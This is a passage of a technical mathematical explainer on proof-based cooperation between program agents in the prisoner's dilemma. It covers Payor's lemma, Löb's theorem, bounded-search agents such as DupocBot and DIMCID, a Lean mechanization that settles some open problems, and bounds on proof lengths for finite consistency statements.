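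Proving that the agent is unexploitable doesn't require Löb's theorem either. If the agent cooperates, PA proves □p → q. By necessitation, PA also proves □(□p → q), so it proves p. By necessitation again, PA proves □p, so it proves q, and by soundness the opponent cooperates. A commenter on Critch's post proves a similar fact inside PA using inner necessitation, which this argument doesn't need because it is made from outside PA.

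The agents still refer to themselves. An agent's test mentions its own move, and two agents that read each other's code must also mention each other, so writing such an agent as a formula of PA still requires the diagonal lemma, as it does for FairBot. The proof of cooperation no longer needs the additional self-referring sentence used to prove Löb's theorem. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that Löb's theorem itself could be proved without that sentence, by constructing a proof that refers to itself as a whole. Payor's lemma is a different theorem, so it doesn't settle this conjecture.

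The placement of the inner box matters. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor also considers an agent that tries to prove p → q, with no box around p. CIMCIC uses this test with a limited search. Payor's argument that such an agent cooperates needs p → □p ("if I cooperate, this is provable"), which he proves using inner necessitation.

### Groups

For three agents, Critch lets A, B and C stand for the statements that the first, second and third agents cooperate, and E for the statement that they all do. Each agent may search for proofs in its own extension of PA, and □_E X means that all three systems prove X. An agent cooperates if its own system proves □_E E → E. Together, the three rules give □_E(□_E E → E) → E, and applying Payor's Lemma to □_E yields E.

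Commenters argued over whether □_E describes a proof system, since PA has infinitely many axioms, which can't be joined into a single sentence. Critch replied that □_E doesn't have to describe a proof system. Necessitation and distribution hold for □_E because they hold for each system separately.

Another commenter raised a more serious objection. An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so an agent that could prove "there is no proof that everyone cooperates" would pass its own test and cooperate with anyone. The commenter asked why anybody would build such a self-destructive agent. Payor answered that, by Löb's theorem, the agent can never prove that statement, but conceded that the construction may work only because "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out".

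The reply is right if all members search in the same system, but a stronger system can prove that a weaker one doesn't prove a given statement. Suppose A searches in PA+1, its only partner is DefectBot, and □_E combines PA+1 with PA, the system assigned to DefectBot. E is then provably false, so □_E E would mean that PA proves a contradiction. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves □_E E → E, and A cooperates with DefectBot.

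Even with one shared system, unexploitability depends on Löb's theorem, because when A cooperates it has proved only □E → E, and the theorem is needed to derive E from that. Critch's post presents its agents as unexploitable without Löb's theorem, which is true of the two-agent version above but not of this group.

Payor describes two other groups. In one, each member tests whether its own provable cooperation makes the others cooperate, so A's rule is A ↔ □(□A → B ∧ C). Payor's proof removes one member at a time and uses inner necessitation, though he doesn't name it. No proof can avoid inner necessitation, because there is a countermodel without it. The countermodel has three worlds in a circle, with only the next world accessible from each. A is false only at world 0, B only at world 1 and C only at world 2. All three rules hold at every world, yet some member defects at each. Inner necessitation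 corresponds to transitivity, which this frame lacks.

In Payor's other group, the members agree on a shared process X and cooperate exactly when X provably activates. X activates exactly when it can prove that its provable activation makes everyone cooperate, so X ↔ □(□X → A ∧ B ∧ C). The members' rules already imply □X → A ∧ B ∧ C, so applying necessitation twice proves that everyone cooperates. Payor calls this his cleanest solution for groups but warns that a central process can be manipulated.

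The verification requirements differ accordingly. All the agents in the table search for proofs in PA, and every argument that an agent is unexploitable also depends on PA being sound.

| Agents | To prove cooperation | To prove unexploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | Löb's theorem | nothing further |
| Two Payor-style FairBots | necessitation, distribution | necessitation |
| Critch's group | necessitation, distribution | Löb's theorem |
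| Payor's group without a shared process | necessitation, distribution, inner necessitation | necessitation |
| Payor's group with a shared process | necessitation | nothing further |

Payor hoped his constructions would reach beyond Löb's theorem, but then found they may be closer to it than he had thought. If X's test has no inner box, so that X ↔ □(X → A), the construction gives a proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □A → A. X is equivalent to a boxed sentence, so X implies □X by inner necessitation. X also implies □X → □A by distribution, so it implies □A, and therefore A by the assumption. PA has now proved X → A, so it also proves □(X → A), which is equivalent to X, and A follows. This X is □ψ, where ψ is the self-referring sentence from the usual proof.

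### Is it the same FairBot?

In GL, a Payor-style FairBot makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent. If PA proves q, it also proves the weaker statement □p → q, so □q implies p. Conversely, suppose p. Since p is equivalent to a boxed sentence, inner necessitation gives □p and then □□p. Distributing the box in □(□p → q) gives □□p → □q, so □q follows. The agent's equation therefore implies FairBot's, p ↔ □q.

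Going back from FairBot's equation to Payor's does require Löb's axiom, because one has to show that □(□□q → q) implies □q. *Is there only one FairBot?* proves the equivalence by substituting □q for p in Payor's equation and using the uniqueness of fixed points. It also shows that another definition, from a post by Slepnev, describes the same agent. A follow-up to the Kripke-frame post is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

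All the match tables for FairBot therefore also apply to the Payor-style version, and proving that it defects against DefectBot still requires PA+1. Payor worried that assuming "my opponent will think I cooperate" might be too strong and cause unnecessary defections. The equivalence shows that, with unlimited search in PA, this assumption causes no defections that FairBot would have avoided.

Prompted by the repeated rediscoveries, *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself and consults no third party is FairBot. The agent that tests □□q was the counterexample. The author replied that although this agent is unexploitable, PA+1 can't prove it, because PA+1 can't prove that the agent defects against DefectBot.

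*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), a forum post by Demski, describes the equivalence in terms of trust. If □x is belief in x, and □(□x → x) is trust in that belief, then Löb's theorem makes trust and belief equivalent. This can't be right for probabilities, because someone can trust their estimate of x's probability while considering x unlikely. Demski therefore expects Payor's lemma to generalize better to uncertain reasoning, but he has no decision procedure for that case yet. The forum's topic page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still lists a probabilistic version only as a possibility.

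### Limited proof length

A bounded form of the lemma seems to exist only as a conjecture and a claim in the comments below Critch's post. Critch conjectured that if x has a short proof of being equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x implies x", then x has a proof of medium length. He said he hadn't worked out the calculations precisely. Duclaux and colleagues work in Lean and use the bounded Löb theorem instead.

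The two-agent proof is short enough to show where the lengths matter. What follows is an inference from it, and no proof assistant has checked it. Give each agent an outer budget a for its own search and an inner budget b for the proof it imagines, both depending on k:

p ↔ □ₐ(□_b p → q) and q ↔ □ₐ(□_b q → p).

- A proof of p with b characters becomes a proof of □_b q → p if one adds about C·lg k characters. For □_b p to imply q, a must be at least b + C·lg k.
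- The proof system S then has one general proof of □_b p → q, of N characters, for all large k. Filling in a particular k makes it N + C·lg k characters long, and a must be at least that too.

S never has to verify that an arbitrary short proof is cheap to check, so bounded inner necessitation drops out. With a = k, b = k/2 and the earlier illustrative values (N a million, C 1,000), both conditions hold from about 1.02 million on. The bounded Löb theorem needed about 206 million, even with a linear cost of verification. (The real N would differ between the two proofs.)

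The difficulty returns with DefectBot, because the agent cooperates with it if a is large enough for S to check every string of up to b characters within that limit. To see why, suppose p had a proof of at most b characters. The agent would then cooperate, which it does only if it has proved that p has no such proof. Since S is sound, this is a contradiction, so p has no such proof. S can verify this by checking every string, so the agent proves □_b p → ⊥ and cooperates. DupocBot never cooperates with DefectBot, so the two kinds of FairBot are no longer equivalent. The proof of equivalence fails at the step from p to □p, because a proof that a search succeeds may be much longer than the proof the search finds.

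The agent is safe if b is large enough to cover that extra length, because whenever it cooperates, p has a proof within b, and soundness implies that the opponent cooperates. But this argument requires b to exceed a, while the cooperation proof requires a to exceed b.

Payor proposes a bounded agent that would avoid this problem. It looks for a proof, of some length i up to k, that the opponent cooperates if the agent's own cooperation has a proof of length i + C. The inner budget, i + C, is then slightly larger than the length of the proof the agent finds, but can still be far smaller than k. Payor claims that two such agents cooperate when their budgets are large enough. He also claims that the allowance C doesn't open them to exploitation, because proving their own cooperation takes only a constant number of extra steps. Verification would then take far fewer steps than the constant multiple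 of i that Critch and colleagues assume, let alone the 16th power that Duclaux and colleagues prove.

Replacing i + C with a function h(i) at least as large as the proven bound for verifying proofs should repair this. For large k, a proof of modest length i is enough for cooperation, and h(i) is still below k. Unexploitability then depends on the bound holding for ordinary finite proofs. S doesn't have to prove the bound, so a Lean proof wouldn't have to cover models of arithmetic with infinitely long "proofs". Somebody would still have to write out the verification and count its symbols, so it is unclear how much work this would save. The Lean proof would also be about a new agent. DupocBot's test has no inner box, so proving that it cooperates with itself would still need the bounded Löb theorem or some other argument.

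## Which published results did the mechanization settle or correct?

Critch and colleagues ended their 2022 study of DupocBot and its relatives with ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues settle two of them for their proof system S and overturn an answer in the 2022 paper. One of the problems is DupocBot's match against its mirror image. The other problem and the wrong answer both concern DIMCID, an agent that was meant to defect only against exploiters but defects against everyone when its budget is large enough.

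### DupocBot against CupodBot

DupocBot's mirror image is CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects only if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent defects against it, so it never exploits anyone if the proof system is sound. When k is small, it is easy to exploit. For example, CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because any proof that DefectBot defects is longer than 10.

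Critch and colleagues conjectured that "outcome(DUPOC(k),CUPOD(k))==(D,C)" for large values of k, meaning that DupocBot defects and gets 4 points while CupodBot cooperates and gets none. They rejected a symmetry argument for this result, which says that the two agents are mirror images and so should make opposite moves, with DupocBot defecting because it is unexploitable. The argument fails, they wrote, because "the letters C and D are not switched inside the proof_checker subroutine". They expected a proof to require reasoning about one agent's search running out while the other agent is unable to prove that it does.

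Soundness already rules out one of the four possible outcomes. DupocBot tries to prove φ, the statement "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", and CupodBot tries to prove ψ, the statement "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)".

| DupocBot finds a proof of φ | CupodBot finds a proof of ψ | DupocBot, CupodBot | Compatible with soundness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | C, D | no, because φ and ψ would both be false |
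| yes | no | C, C | yes |
| no | yes | D, D | yes |
| no | no | D, C | yes |

To prove the conjecture, one has to exclude the two cases where one search succeeds and the other fails. Duclaux and colleagues do this with a method they call transposition, which uses the two constants c_C and c_D that stand for the moves in S:

1. Take any proof of φ in S and exchange c_C and c_D everywhere in it.
2. The result is still a proof. The rules of logic treat all constants alike, and PA's axioms don't mention these two. The axiom that does mention them becomes its own second copy, which S also has as an axiom.
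3. The new proof is as long as the old one, because every symbol counts as one, whichever symbol it is.
4. The new proof ends with φ after the exchange, and this sentence is ψ. "Plays c_C" has become "plays c_D", and each program's name has become the other's.
5. The same exchange turns any proof of ψ into an equally long proof of φ. The two searches therefore succeed together or fail together.
6. They can't both succeed, so both fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

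This result holds at every budget k, whereas the 2022 conjecture covered only large k. It also shows that φ and ψ are true and that S proves both, but only with proofs longer than k, which the agents can't find. The argument doesn't depend on why a search fails, so it avoids the difficulty that Critch and colleagues expected.

Step 4 relies on how S names programs. In S, the names of DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) differ only in the order of c_C and c_D, so exchanging the constants turns one name into the other. If CupodBot's name were an ordinary number, the exchange would not change it, and the sentence would still be about CupodBot. A program whose search is about provability also contains the name of a formula, and Duclaux and colleagues build those names in the same way.

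The method applies to any two programs that return a move against each other. If both are replaced by their mirror images, both moves are reversed. The proof follows a program step by step:

- If the program returns a fixed move, its mirror image returns the other move.
- If it simulates another program and acts on the result, its mirror image simulates the mirrored program, gets the opposite result, and takes the corresponding branch.
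- If it searches for a proof, its mirror image searches for the exchanged sentence with the same budget, and the two searches succeed or fail together.

Transposition, which swaps cooperation and defection, shows that DupocBot's cooperation with itself and CupodBot's defection against itself are the same result and hold at the same budgets. Critch and colleagues had derived them separately. Transposition also settles the match between CIMCIC and its mirror image, DIMDID, which defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects". The two make opposite moves and CIMCIC is unexploitable, so CIMCIC defects and DIMDID cooperates.

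### Would another encoding give another outcome?

Critch and colleagues' objection was correct for their setting. They assumed only that the proof system was efficient in certain ways, which doesn't guarantee that it treats C and D symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by building a system whose proof checker stays the same when C and D are swapped. They claim the result only for that system.

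Even small asymmetries break the argument. If S lacked the second copy of its axiom about the moves, one could still derive that copy in a few lines, but the exchanged proof would be slightly longer. A proof of φ that just fit the budget might then correspond to a proof of ψ that didn't. A length measure that counted c_D as two symbols and c_C as one would cause the same problem.

The simplest way to represent the moves would be with axioms stating that c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, but exchanging the constants can then turn a proof into something that isn't a proof. Programs that reason about payoffs would also cause problems, because an axiom such as "mutual c_C gives 3 points" is no longer true after the exchange. None of the programs in the Lean library refers to payoffs.

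This shows only that the argument would fail, not that the outcome would change. Unequal budgets do change the outcome, even in S. CupodBot(10) can't prove anything about DupocBot because the sentence it needs to prove is longer than 10 symbols, so it cooperates with DupocBot(m) for every m. S has a single general proof of this, which fits into DupocBot's budget when m is large, so DupocBot(m) then cooperates too. By the same argument with the budgets swapped, CupodBot(m) and DupocBot(10) both defect when m is large.

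A sufficiently lopsided encoding has the same effect as unequal budgets. Suppose S fixes which constant is 0, and k is written as a row of k marks in the sentences CupodBot tries to prove, but in binary in DupocBot's. CupodBot(k) then needs a proof of a sentence with more than k symbols, so its search always fails and it cooperates. DupocBot can prove this at large budgets, so it cooperates too. The outcome therefore depends on the encoding, but this encoding also makes CupodBot cooperate with DefectBot at every budget. Critch and colleagues expect CupodBot to defect there once its budget reaches a billion characters, so they would hardly accept the encoding.

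The harder cases are proof systems that treat the two moves similarly but not identically. For both agents to cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove, within k symbols, that a search with the same budget fails, and for both to defect, CupodBot would have to prove this. Nobody has shown in general whether such short proofs exist, so Open Problem 3 is still open for the 2022 paper's unspecified proof systems.

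### DIMCID defects against everyone

DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", searches for a proof of length at most k that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues introduced it as a way of "defecting if the opponent would exploit you". In their Example 5.3, an exercise they marked as easy, they asked for DIMCID's outcomes against CooperateBot and against DefectBot. A footnote gives the answers as "(C,C) and (D,D), respectively", without proof.

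The answer for CooperateBot, that DIMCID cooperates, looks right because CooperateBot never defects, but defection is equally consistent. If DIMCID cooperates, the implication "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is false, so DIMCID has no proof of it and cooperates as assumed. If DIMCID defects, the implication is true because its premise is false. DIMCID may then have a proof of it, which would make DIMCID defect.

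Duclaux and colleagues show that the outcome is defection when k is large. Let d be the statement "DIMCID(k) defects against its opponent" and e the statement "the opponent defects against DIMCID(k)". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬d → e.

1. Suppose d has a proof of at most k/2 symbols.
2. A few more lines turn it into a proof of ¬d → e, because an implication follows from the falsity of its premise. These lines have to write out e, which contains the names of both players. For a given opponent and large k, the whole proof still has fewer than k symbols.
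3. DIMCID's search therefore succeeds and DIMCID defects, so d is true.
4. S can prove steps 1 to 3 for all large k at once. So S proves that if d has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, then d is true. By the bounded Löb theorem, d is true for all large k.

The argument assumes nothing about e, so it applies whatever the opponent does. DIMCID therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates, so their match does not end in mutual cooperation. The 2022 answer for DefectBot remains correct.

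The limit of k/2 in step 1 comes from similar proofs in the 2022 paper. The printed proof by Duclaux and colleagues goes directly from a proof of d within k symbols to a proof of ¬d → e within k symbols, which leaves no room for the extra lines. They report that Lean has checked all their results, so the omission should affect only the printed proof.

Unlike transposition, this proof doesn't depend on any special feature of S. It needs only the bounded Löb theorem, which Critch and colleagues use throughout, so it refutes their example under their own assumptions. They don't appear to have replied.

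DIMCID fails because it defects when it finds a proof, which makes the premise "I cooperate" false and the implication true whatever the opponent does. CIMCIC also searches for a proof of an implication that starts with "if I cooperate", but it cooperates when it finds one, so the premise is true and the implication holds only if the opponent cooperates as well. An informal reader may also take DIMCID's test to mean "if I *were* to cooperate, my opponent would defect". That statement is false when the opponent is CooperateBot, but DIMCID's formula cannot express it.

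Duclaux and colleagues conclude that DIMCID behaves like DefectBot. This is true for each opponent once k is large enough, but no single k is large enough for all opponents. Only finitely many proofs have length at most k, and each opponent requires a proof of a different sentence. DIMCID(k) therefore defects against finitely many programs and cooperates with all the others, including programs with names longer than k symbols that always defect, which exploit it. For the same reason, the answer printed in 2022 is correct when k is very small.

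### DupocBot against DIMCID

Open Problem 6 asks: "What is outcome(DUPOC(k),DIMCID(k))?" Critch and colleagues suspected that one search might succeed while the other fails, and didn't know which. Now that DIMCID's behaviour is known, the answer takes two steps:

1. For large k, DIMCID's search succeeds, and DIMCID defects.
2. DupocBot looks for a proof that DIMCID cooperates. This is false, so by soundness it has no proof of any length, and DupocBot defects.

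Both agents therefore defect when k is large. But step 1 needs a slightly stronger result than the DIMCID theorem Duclaux and colleagues published. Their theorem gives a threshold for k for each fixed opponent. Here the opponent, DupocBot(k), changes with k, so the threshold could in principle always stay above k. It doesn't, because the length of DupocBot(k)'s name grows only in proportion to lg k. The extra lines in the proof about DIMCID therefore still fit into the remaining k/2 symbols, and the bounded Löb theorem applies directly to "DIMCID(k) defects against DupocBot(k)".

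In their conclusion, Critch and colleagues wrote that for Open Problems 3, 5 and 6 they saw "no obvious self-fulfilling prophecy" that the bounded Löb theorem could prove. Problem 6 does have one, the statement that DIMCID defects. It is easy to miss when looking for a self-fulfilling statement about both agents, like those in their other proofs. A proof of mutual defection doesn't cause DupocBot to defect, since DupocBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof of cooperation.

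### Would a careful proof on paper have been enough?

Just after the mistaken DIMCID example, Critch and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against itself and against CupodBot. Each proof starts from a short proof that both agents defect and derives the implication that DIMCID searches for. That step needs only DIMCID's own defection, so the same proof, without the claim about the opponent, covers CooperateBot and every other opponent. The mistake went unnoticed because the exercise came with an answer but no proof.

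The 2014 method of calculating by ranks would also have exposed it. With unlimited search, DIMCID's rule is d ↔ □(¬d → e). Against CooperateBot, e is false, so the rule reduces to d ↔ □d, and DIMCID defects exactly when it can prove that it defects. This is the kind of sentence that Henkin asked about in 1952. The calculation gives these moves for the three matches, with the first-named agent's move first:

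| Match with unlimited search | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot v. its mirror image | C, D | D, C | D, C |
| DIMCID v. CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| FairBot v. DIMCID | C, D | D, D | D, D |

The final moves match those in the Lean theorems at large budgets. A calculation by ranks proves nothing about agents with limited search, but it would have suggested the right conjecture for Open Problem 6 and given a reason to recheck the exercise. Critch and colleagues knew of the Haskell program that automates the method, and one of their open problems is to write a version that reports the proof lengths each search needs.

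Transposition makes a stronger case for Lean. The idea fits on a page, and the 2022 paper identified the main obstacle to it without a proof assistant. But the conclusion requires exactly equal proof lengths, so one uncounted symbol or one program name that didn't change with the moves would invalidate the proof. On paper, one could easily write "by symmetry" and overlook the names of formulas inside a program's search. Lean's kernel rejects that step until someone proves that the names, the axioms and the length measure all carry over when the moves are swapped.

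## Which limited-search outcomes are still undecided, and why?

The Lean library of Duclaux and colleagues covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. The library proves the outcome for 69 pairs, but only a conditional theorem for the other nine. At every large enough budget k, the match ends one way if a certain statement has a proof of at most k symbols, and another way if it doesn't. Nobody has shown whether these short proofs exist.

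### The nine pairs

In each of the nine undecided matches, a player searches for a proof of a statement that is true only because another search fails. Soundness, the completeness theorem and the bounded Löb theorem decide most of the other pairs, but none of them shows how long a proof in S, the agents' proof system, must be to establish that a search fails.

Four programs in the list below are new:

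- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and then plays the opposite move.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with other programs if they cooperate with CooperateBot or, failing that, with MirrorBot.
- CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates unless it proves, within k symbols, that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k).
- DupocTrollBot(k) does the same with DupocBot(k) in place of CupodBot(k).

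The outcomes give the first-named player's move first.

| Match | Search that has to fail | No short proof | Short proof found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot v. DBot | DupocBot's own, against DefectBot | D, C | C, C |
| DupocBot v. EBot | DupocBot's own, against DefectBot | D, C | C, C |
| DupocBot v. CupodTrollBot | CupodTrollBot's | D, C | C, C |
| CIMCIC v. DBot | CIMCIC's own, against DefectBot | D, C | C, C |
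| CIMCIC v. EBot | CIMCIC's own, against DefectBot | D, C | C, C |
| CIMCIC v. CupodTrollBot | CupodTrollBot's | D, C | C, C |
| CIMCIC v. DupocTrollBot | DupocTrollBot's | D, C | C, C |
| CIMCIC v. CupodBot | either player's, in this match | D, C | C, C or D, D |
| DupocBot v. DIMDID | either player's, in this match | D, C | C, C or D, D |

The last two rows are equivalent. Exchanging C and D turns CIMCIC into DIMDID and CupodBot into DupocBot, so by transposition the outcome of either match determines the outcome of the other.

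DupocBot's match against CupodBot has the same form, because CupodBot cooperates only when its search fails. Transposition decides that match by showing that the two searches succeed or fail together. This argument doesn't apply to the nine undecided pairs, because the players in each pair aren't mirror images of each other.

The conditional theorems leave open whether the same case holds at every large budget k. A short proof could exist for some k and not for others, and the outcome would then change back and forth as k grows.

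Duclaux and colleagues report all nine pairs as if no short proof existed. They call this a convention, and none of their theorems assumes it. The calculation by ranks gives the same nine outcomes for unlimited search. For example, the unlimited version of CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when ¬□⊥ is true. PA can't prove ¬□⊥, so FairBot defects. This agreement doesn't show that the convention is right for limited search, where only the length of such proofs is in question.

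The convention slightly affects one of their experiments. They simulated populations of eight programs, in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. Two pairs among the eight are undecided, DupocBot with DBot and DupocBot with EBot. Under the convention, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they assumed instead that the short proofs exist, 959 did, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation stopped.

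### AntiBot

When a search with budget k fails, S cannot always prove this within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose such a proof exists. AntiBot finds it and cooperates. But S is sound, so AntiBot defects. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.
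2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects against itself.
3. The statement "AntiBot(k) defects against itself" is now true, and S can prove it by checking every candidate proof. By step 1, any proof of it has more than k symbols.

A proof that AntiBot defects would also show that its search failed. So at every budget, some search fails and S can't prove within that budget that it failed. AntiBot's statement is a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, equivalent to "I have no proof of at most k symbols".

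CIMCIC is in nearly the same position against DefectBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, DefectBot cooperates". Since DefectBot never cooperates, this statement amounts to "I defect". By the same argument, CIMCIC(k) finds no proof and defects. Any proof that CIMCIC(k) defects against DefectBot must have at least about k symbols, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof of the implication.

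These examples don't show that every failed search is this hard to certify. For DupocBot's match with CupodTrollBot, the question depends on how S proves its own consistency.

### From CupodTrollBot to consistency

CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so this search fails at every budget and CupodTrollBot cooperates. The statement that DupocBot(k) tries to prove, "CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with me", is therefore true. If it has a proof of at most k symbols, both players cooperate. Otherwise DupocBot defects and exploits CupodTrollBot.

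To prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, S has to show that it has no proof of up to k symbols that DupocBot is CupodBot. S can easily prove that DupocBot is not CupodBot, but an inconsistent system could prove both this and the opposite. CupodTrollBot would then find the false proof and defect.

Let Con(n) be the sentence of S that states "no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction". S can prove Con(n) for each particular n by a finite check. A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates leads to a proof of Con(n) for an n just below k:

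1. Suppose DupocBot finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with it.
2. CupodTrollBot cooperates only if its search fails. A few more lines therefore prove that S has no proof, within k symbols, that DupocBot is CupodBot.
3. Anything follows from a contradiction. If S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof, within k symbols, that DupocBot is CupodBot.
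4. S can carry out step 3 in general, so adding it to the proof from step 2 gives a proof of Con(n).

Duclaux and colleagues checked the exact lengths in Lean. The number n is k − O(log k), and the proof of Con(n) has at most k + O((log k)²) symbols. The logarithmic terms come from lines in which k is written out. The same holds for all nine pairs. If the short proof exists, S proves its own consistency up to about k in about k symbols.

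Conversely, Con(n), for n slightly above k, implies that CupodTrollBot's search fails, because joining a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot to the easy proof that it isn't would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. If S had a proof of this Con(n) slightly shorter than k symbols, DupocBot could extend it to the proof it needs.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the shortest proof of Con(n) has more or fewer than n symbols. If that proof has at least 1.01n symbols for all large n, all nine matches will end as the convention assumes. If it has at most 0.99n symbols for all large n, DupocBot and CupodTrollBot will both cooperate at large budgets.

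### How long is a proof of Con(n)?

Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, traces the question to Harvey Friedman. In 1979 Friedman proved that a proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist. Pudlák considers consistent theories that contain a weak base theory of arithmetic and whose axioms can be recognized in polynomial time. PA is one of them after small changes to its language.

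AntiBot shows where such a lower bound comes from. Let P(k) be the number of symbols needed in S to verify that a given sentence has a proof of at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for S.

1. Suppose "AntiBot(k) defects against itself" had a proof of at most k symbols. S could verify this in P(k) symbols and conclude that AntiBot cooperates. Together the two proofs would give a contradiction with about k + P(k) symbols.
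2. So Con(n), with n about k + P(k), implies that AntiBot's search fails and that AntiBot defects. S can prove this implication for all k at once.
3. If Con(n) had a proof somewhat shorter than k, then "AntiBot(k) defects against itself" would have a proof of at most k symbols, which is impossible.

Every proof of Con(n) therefore has at least about k symbols, where n is about k + P(k). With a degree-16 polynomial for P, the bound is roughly the 16th root of n. For n = 10³², this gives only about 100 symbols. A better bound on P would raise this lower bound, but this argument can't prove a lower bound of n, because n is always larger than k.

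Pudlák improved the lower bound to a constant multiple of n/(log n)², which still grows more slowly than n. This bound applies to proof systems with an extra rule for naming an object already proved to exist. He thinks it probably also holds for some other systems that can imitate the rule.

Pudlák also answered Friedman's question by showing that proofs of polynomial length exist. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports that his upper bound covers a large class of natural theories. It also shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of a slightly stronger theory, PA plus a weakened consistency statement, and therefore of its own finite consistency. Pudlák later reduced the upper bound to a constant multiple of n for finitely axiomatized theories that can code finite sequences. That result doesn't cover PA, which isn't finitely axiomatized, and even a linear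 bound would decide the nine matches only if the constant were below 1.

These results also use a different measure of proof length from the Lean library. For Pudlák, a proof is a list of formulas in which any earlier line can be reused any number of times. In S, a proof is a tree, and its length includes every symbol of the sequent at each node. Pudlák warns that turning a list into a tree can make a proof exponentially longer. The cut rule in S probably avoids most of this growth, since a proof can derive a lemma once and carry it along, but the lemma's symbols then add to the length at every node that carries it. Lower bounds for lists carry over to S more easily than upper bounds, because a tree can be written out as a list without much extra length.

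Duclaux and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the case they need is open. The published bounds support this. The lower bounds are below n and the polynomial upper bounds are above it, so they don't determine whether the length of the shortest proof is above or below n.

### CupodBot against CIMCIC

The outcome of CupodBot(k) against CIMCIC(k) is Open Problem 5 of Critch and colleagues. They ruled out CupodBot defecting while CIMCIC cooperates, because CupodBot never exploits anyone, but they couldn't decide among the other three outcomes.

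Duclaux and colleagues show that two searches determine the outcome when CIMCIC plays CupodBot. CIMCIC searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates if CIMCIC does, and CupodBot searches for a proof that CIMCIC defects.

| CIMCIC's search | CupodBot's search | CupodBot, CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | C, C |
| fails | succeeds | D, D |
| fails | fails | C, D |

If CIMCIC finds its proof, it cooperates, so "CIMCIC defects" is false and CupodBot can't prove it. If CIMCIC doesn't find one, it defects. CupodBot then defects too if it can prove within k symbols that CIMCIC defects. Otherwise, it cooperates and gets exploited.

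If either search succeeds, S has a proof of its own consistency up to about k. If S had a proof of a contradiction somewhat shorter than k, every search with budget k would succeed, so CIMCIC would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. Both "if CIMCIC cooperates, CupodBot cooperates" and "CIMCIC defects" would then be false. Adding a few lines to a proof of either statement therefore gives a proof that S has no such contradiction.

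This test also works for the other undecided pairs. The test is to assume that every search succeeds and check whether the statement in question is still true. Rank 0 in the tables for unlimited search corresponds to this assumption, because every boxed formula is true there.

The Lean theorem doesn't solve Open Problem 5, because Critch and colleagues' three cases all remain possible. The theorem replaces a question about two programs with a question about proof lengths. By the convention, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

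### A bounded PrudentBot

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. In Open Problem 9, Critch and colleagues ask whether a computationally bounded version exists. They thought existing methods might be enough to build one, but that the attempt might also require new theory. In 2016, Critch had written that it seemed inevitable that other modal agents would have bounded versions.

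Duclaux and colleagues answer yes and add such a program to their library. Their PrudentBot(k) cooperates exactly when S proves two statements within k symbols, that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. They determine its moves against fourteen programs, including itself, at large budgets. Six matches depend on short proofs that may not exist:

| Opponent | No short proof | Short proof found |
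|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDID | D, C | D, D |

PrudentBot defects against the other eight opponents whether or not the short proofs exist. If they don't, it defects against all fourteen, as DefectBot does.

Against DupocBot(k), PrudentBot's second test needs a short proof that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails. If PrudentBot finds the proofs for both tests, it cooperates, and DupocBot does too, because the proof system is sound. Otherwise PrudentBot defects, and DupocBot defects too, because it can't prove the false statement that PrudentBot cooperates. When PrudentBot plays itself, both copies run the same searches, so they both cooperate or both defect.

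The proof budget leaves very little room for cooperation in the match with CIMCIC, because any proof that CIMCIC(k) defects against DefectBot has at least about k symbols and would use almost the whole budget.

Even if S can prove within k symbols that DupocBot's search fails, DupocBot and PrudentBot may not cooperate. DupocBot cooperates only if it proves within k symbols that PrudentBot cooperates, which requires proving that PrudentBot's searches succeed. Verifying a particular k-symbol proof could take far more than k symbols, so DupocBot would probably need a general argument in S that PrudentBot's second search succeeds at every large budget.

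This bounded PrudentBot runs both tests in S, whereas the 2014 agent runs its second test in PA+1. If the short proofs don't exist, the bounded version fails to cooperate with DupocBot and with itself, like the weakened PrudentBot that runs both tests in PA. It fits the literal wording of Open Problem 9, but nobody has shown that it cooperates with anyone.

### Changing the second test

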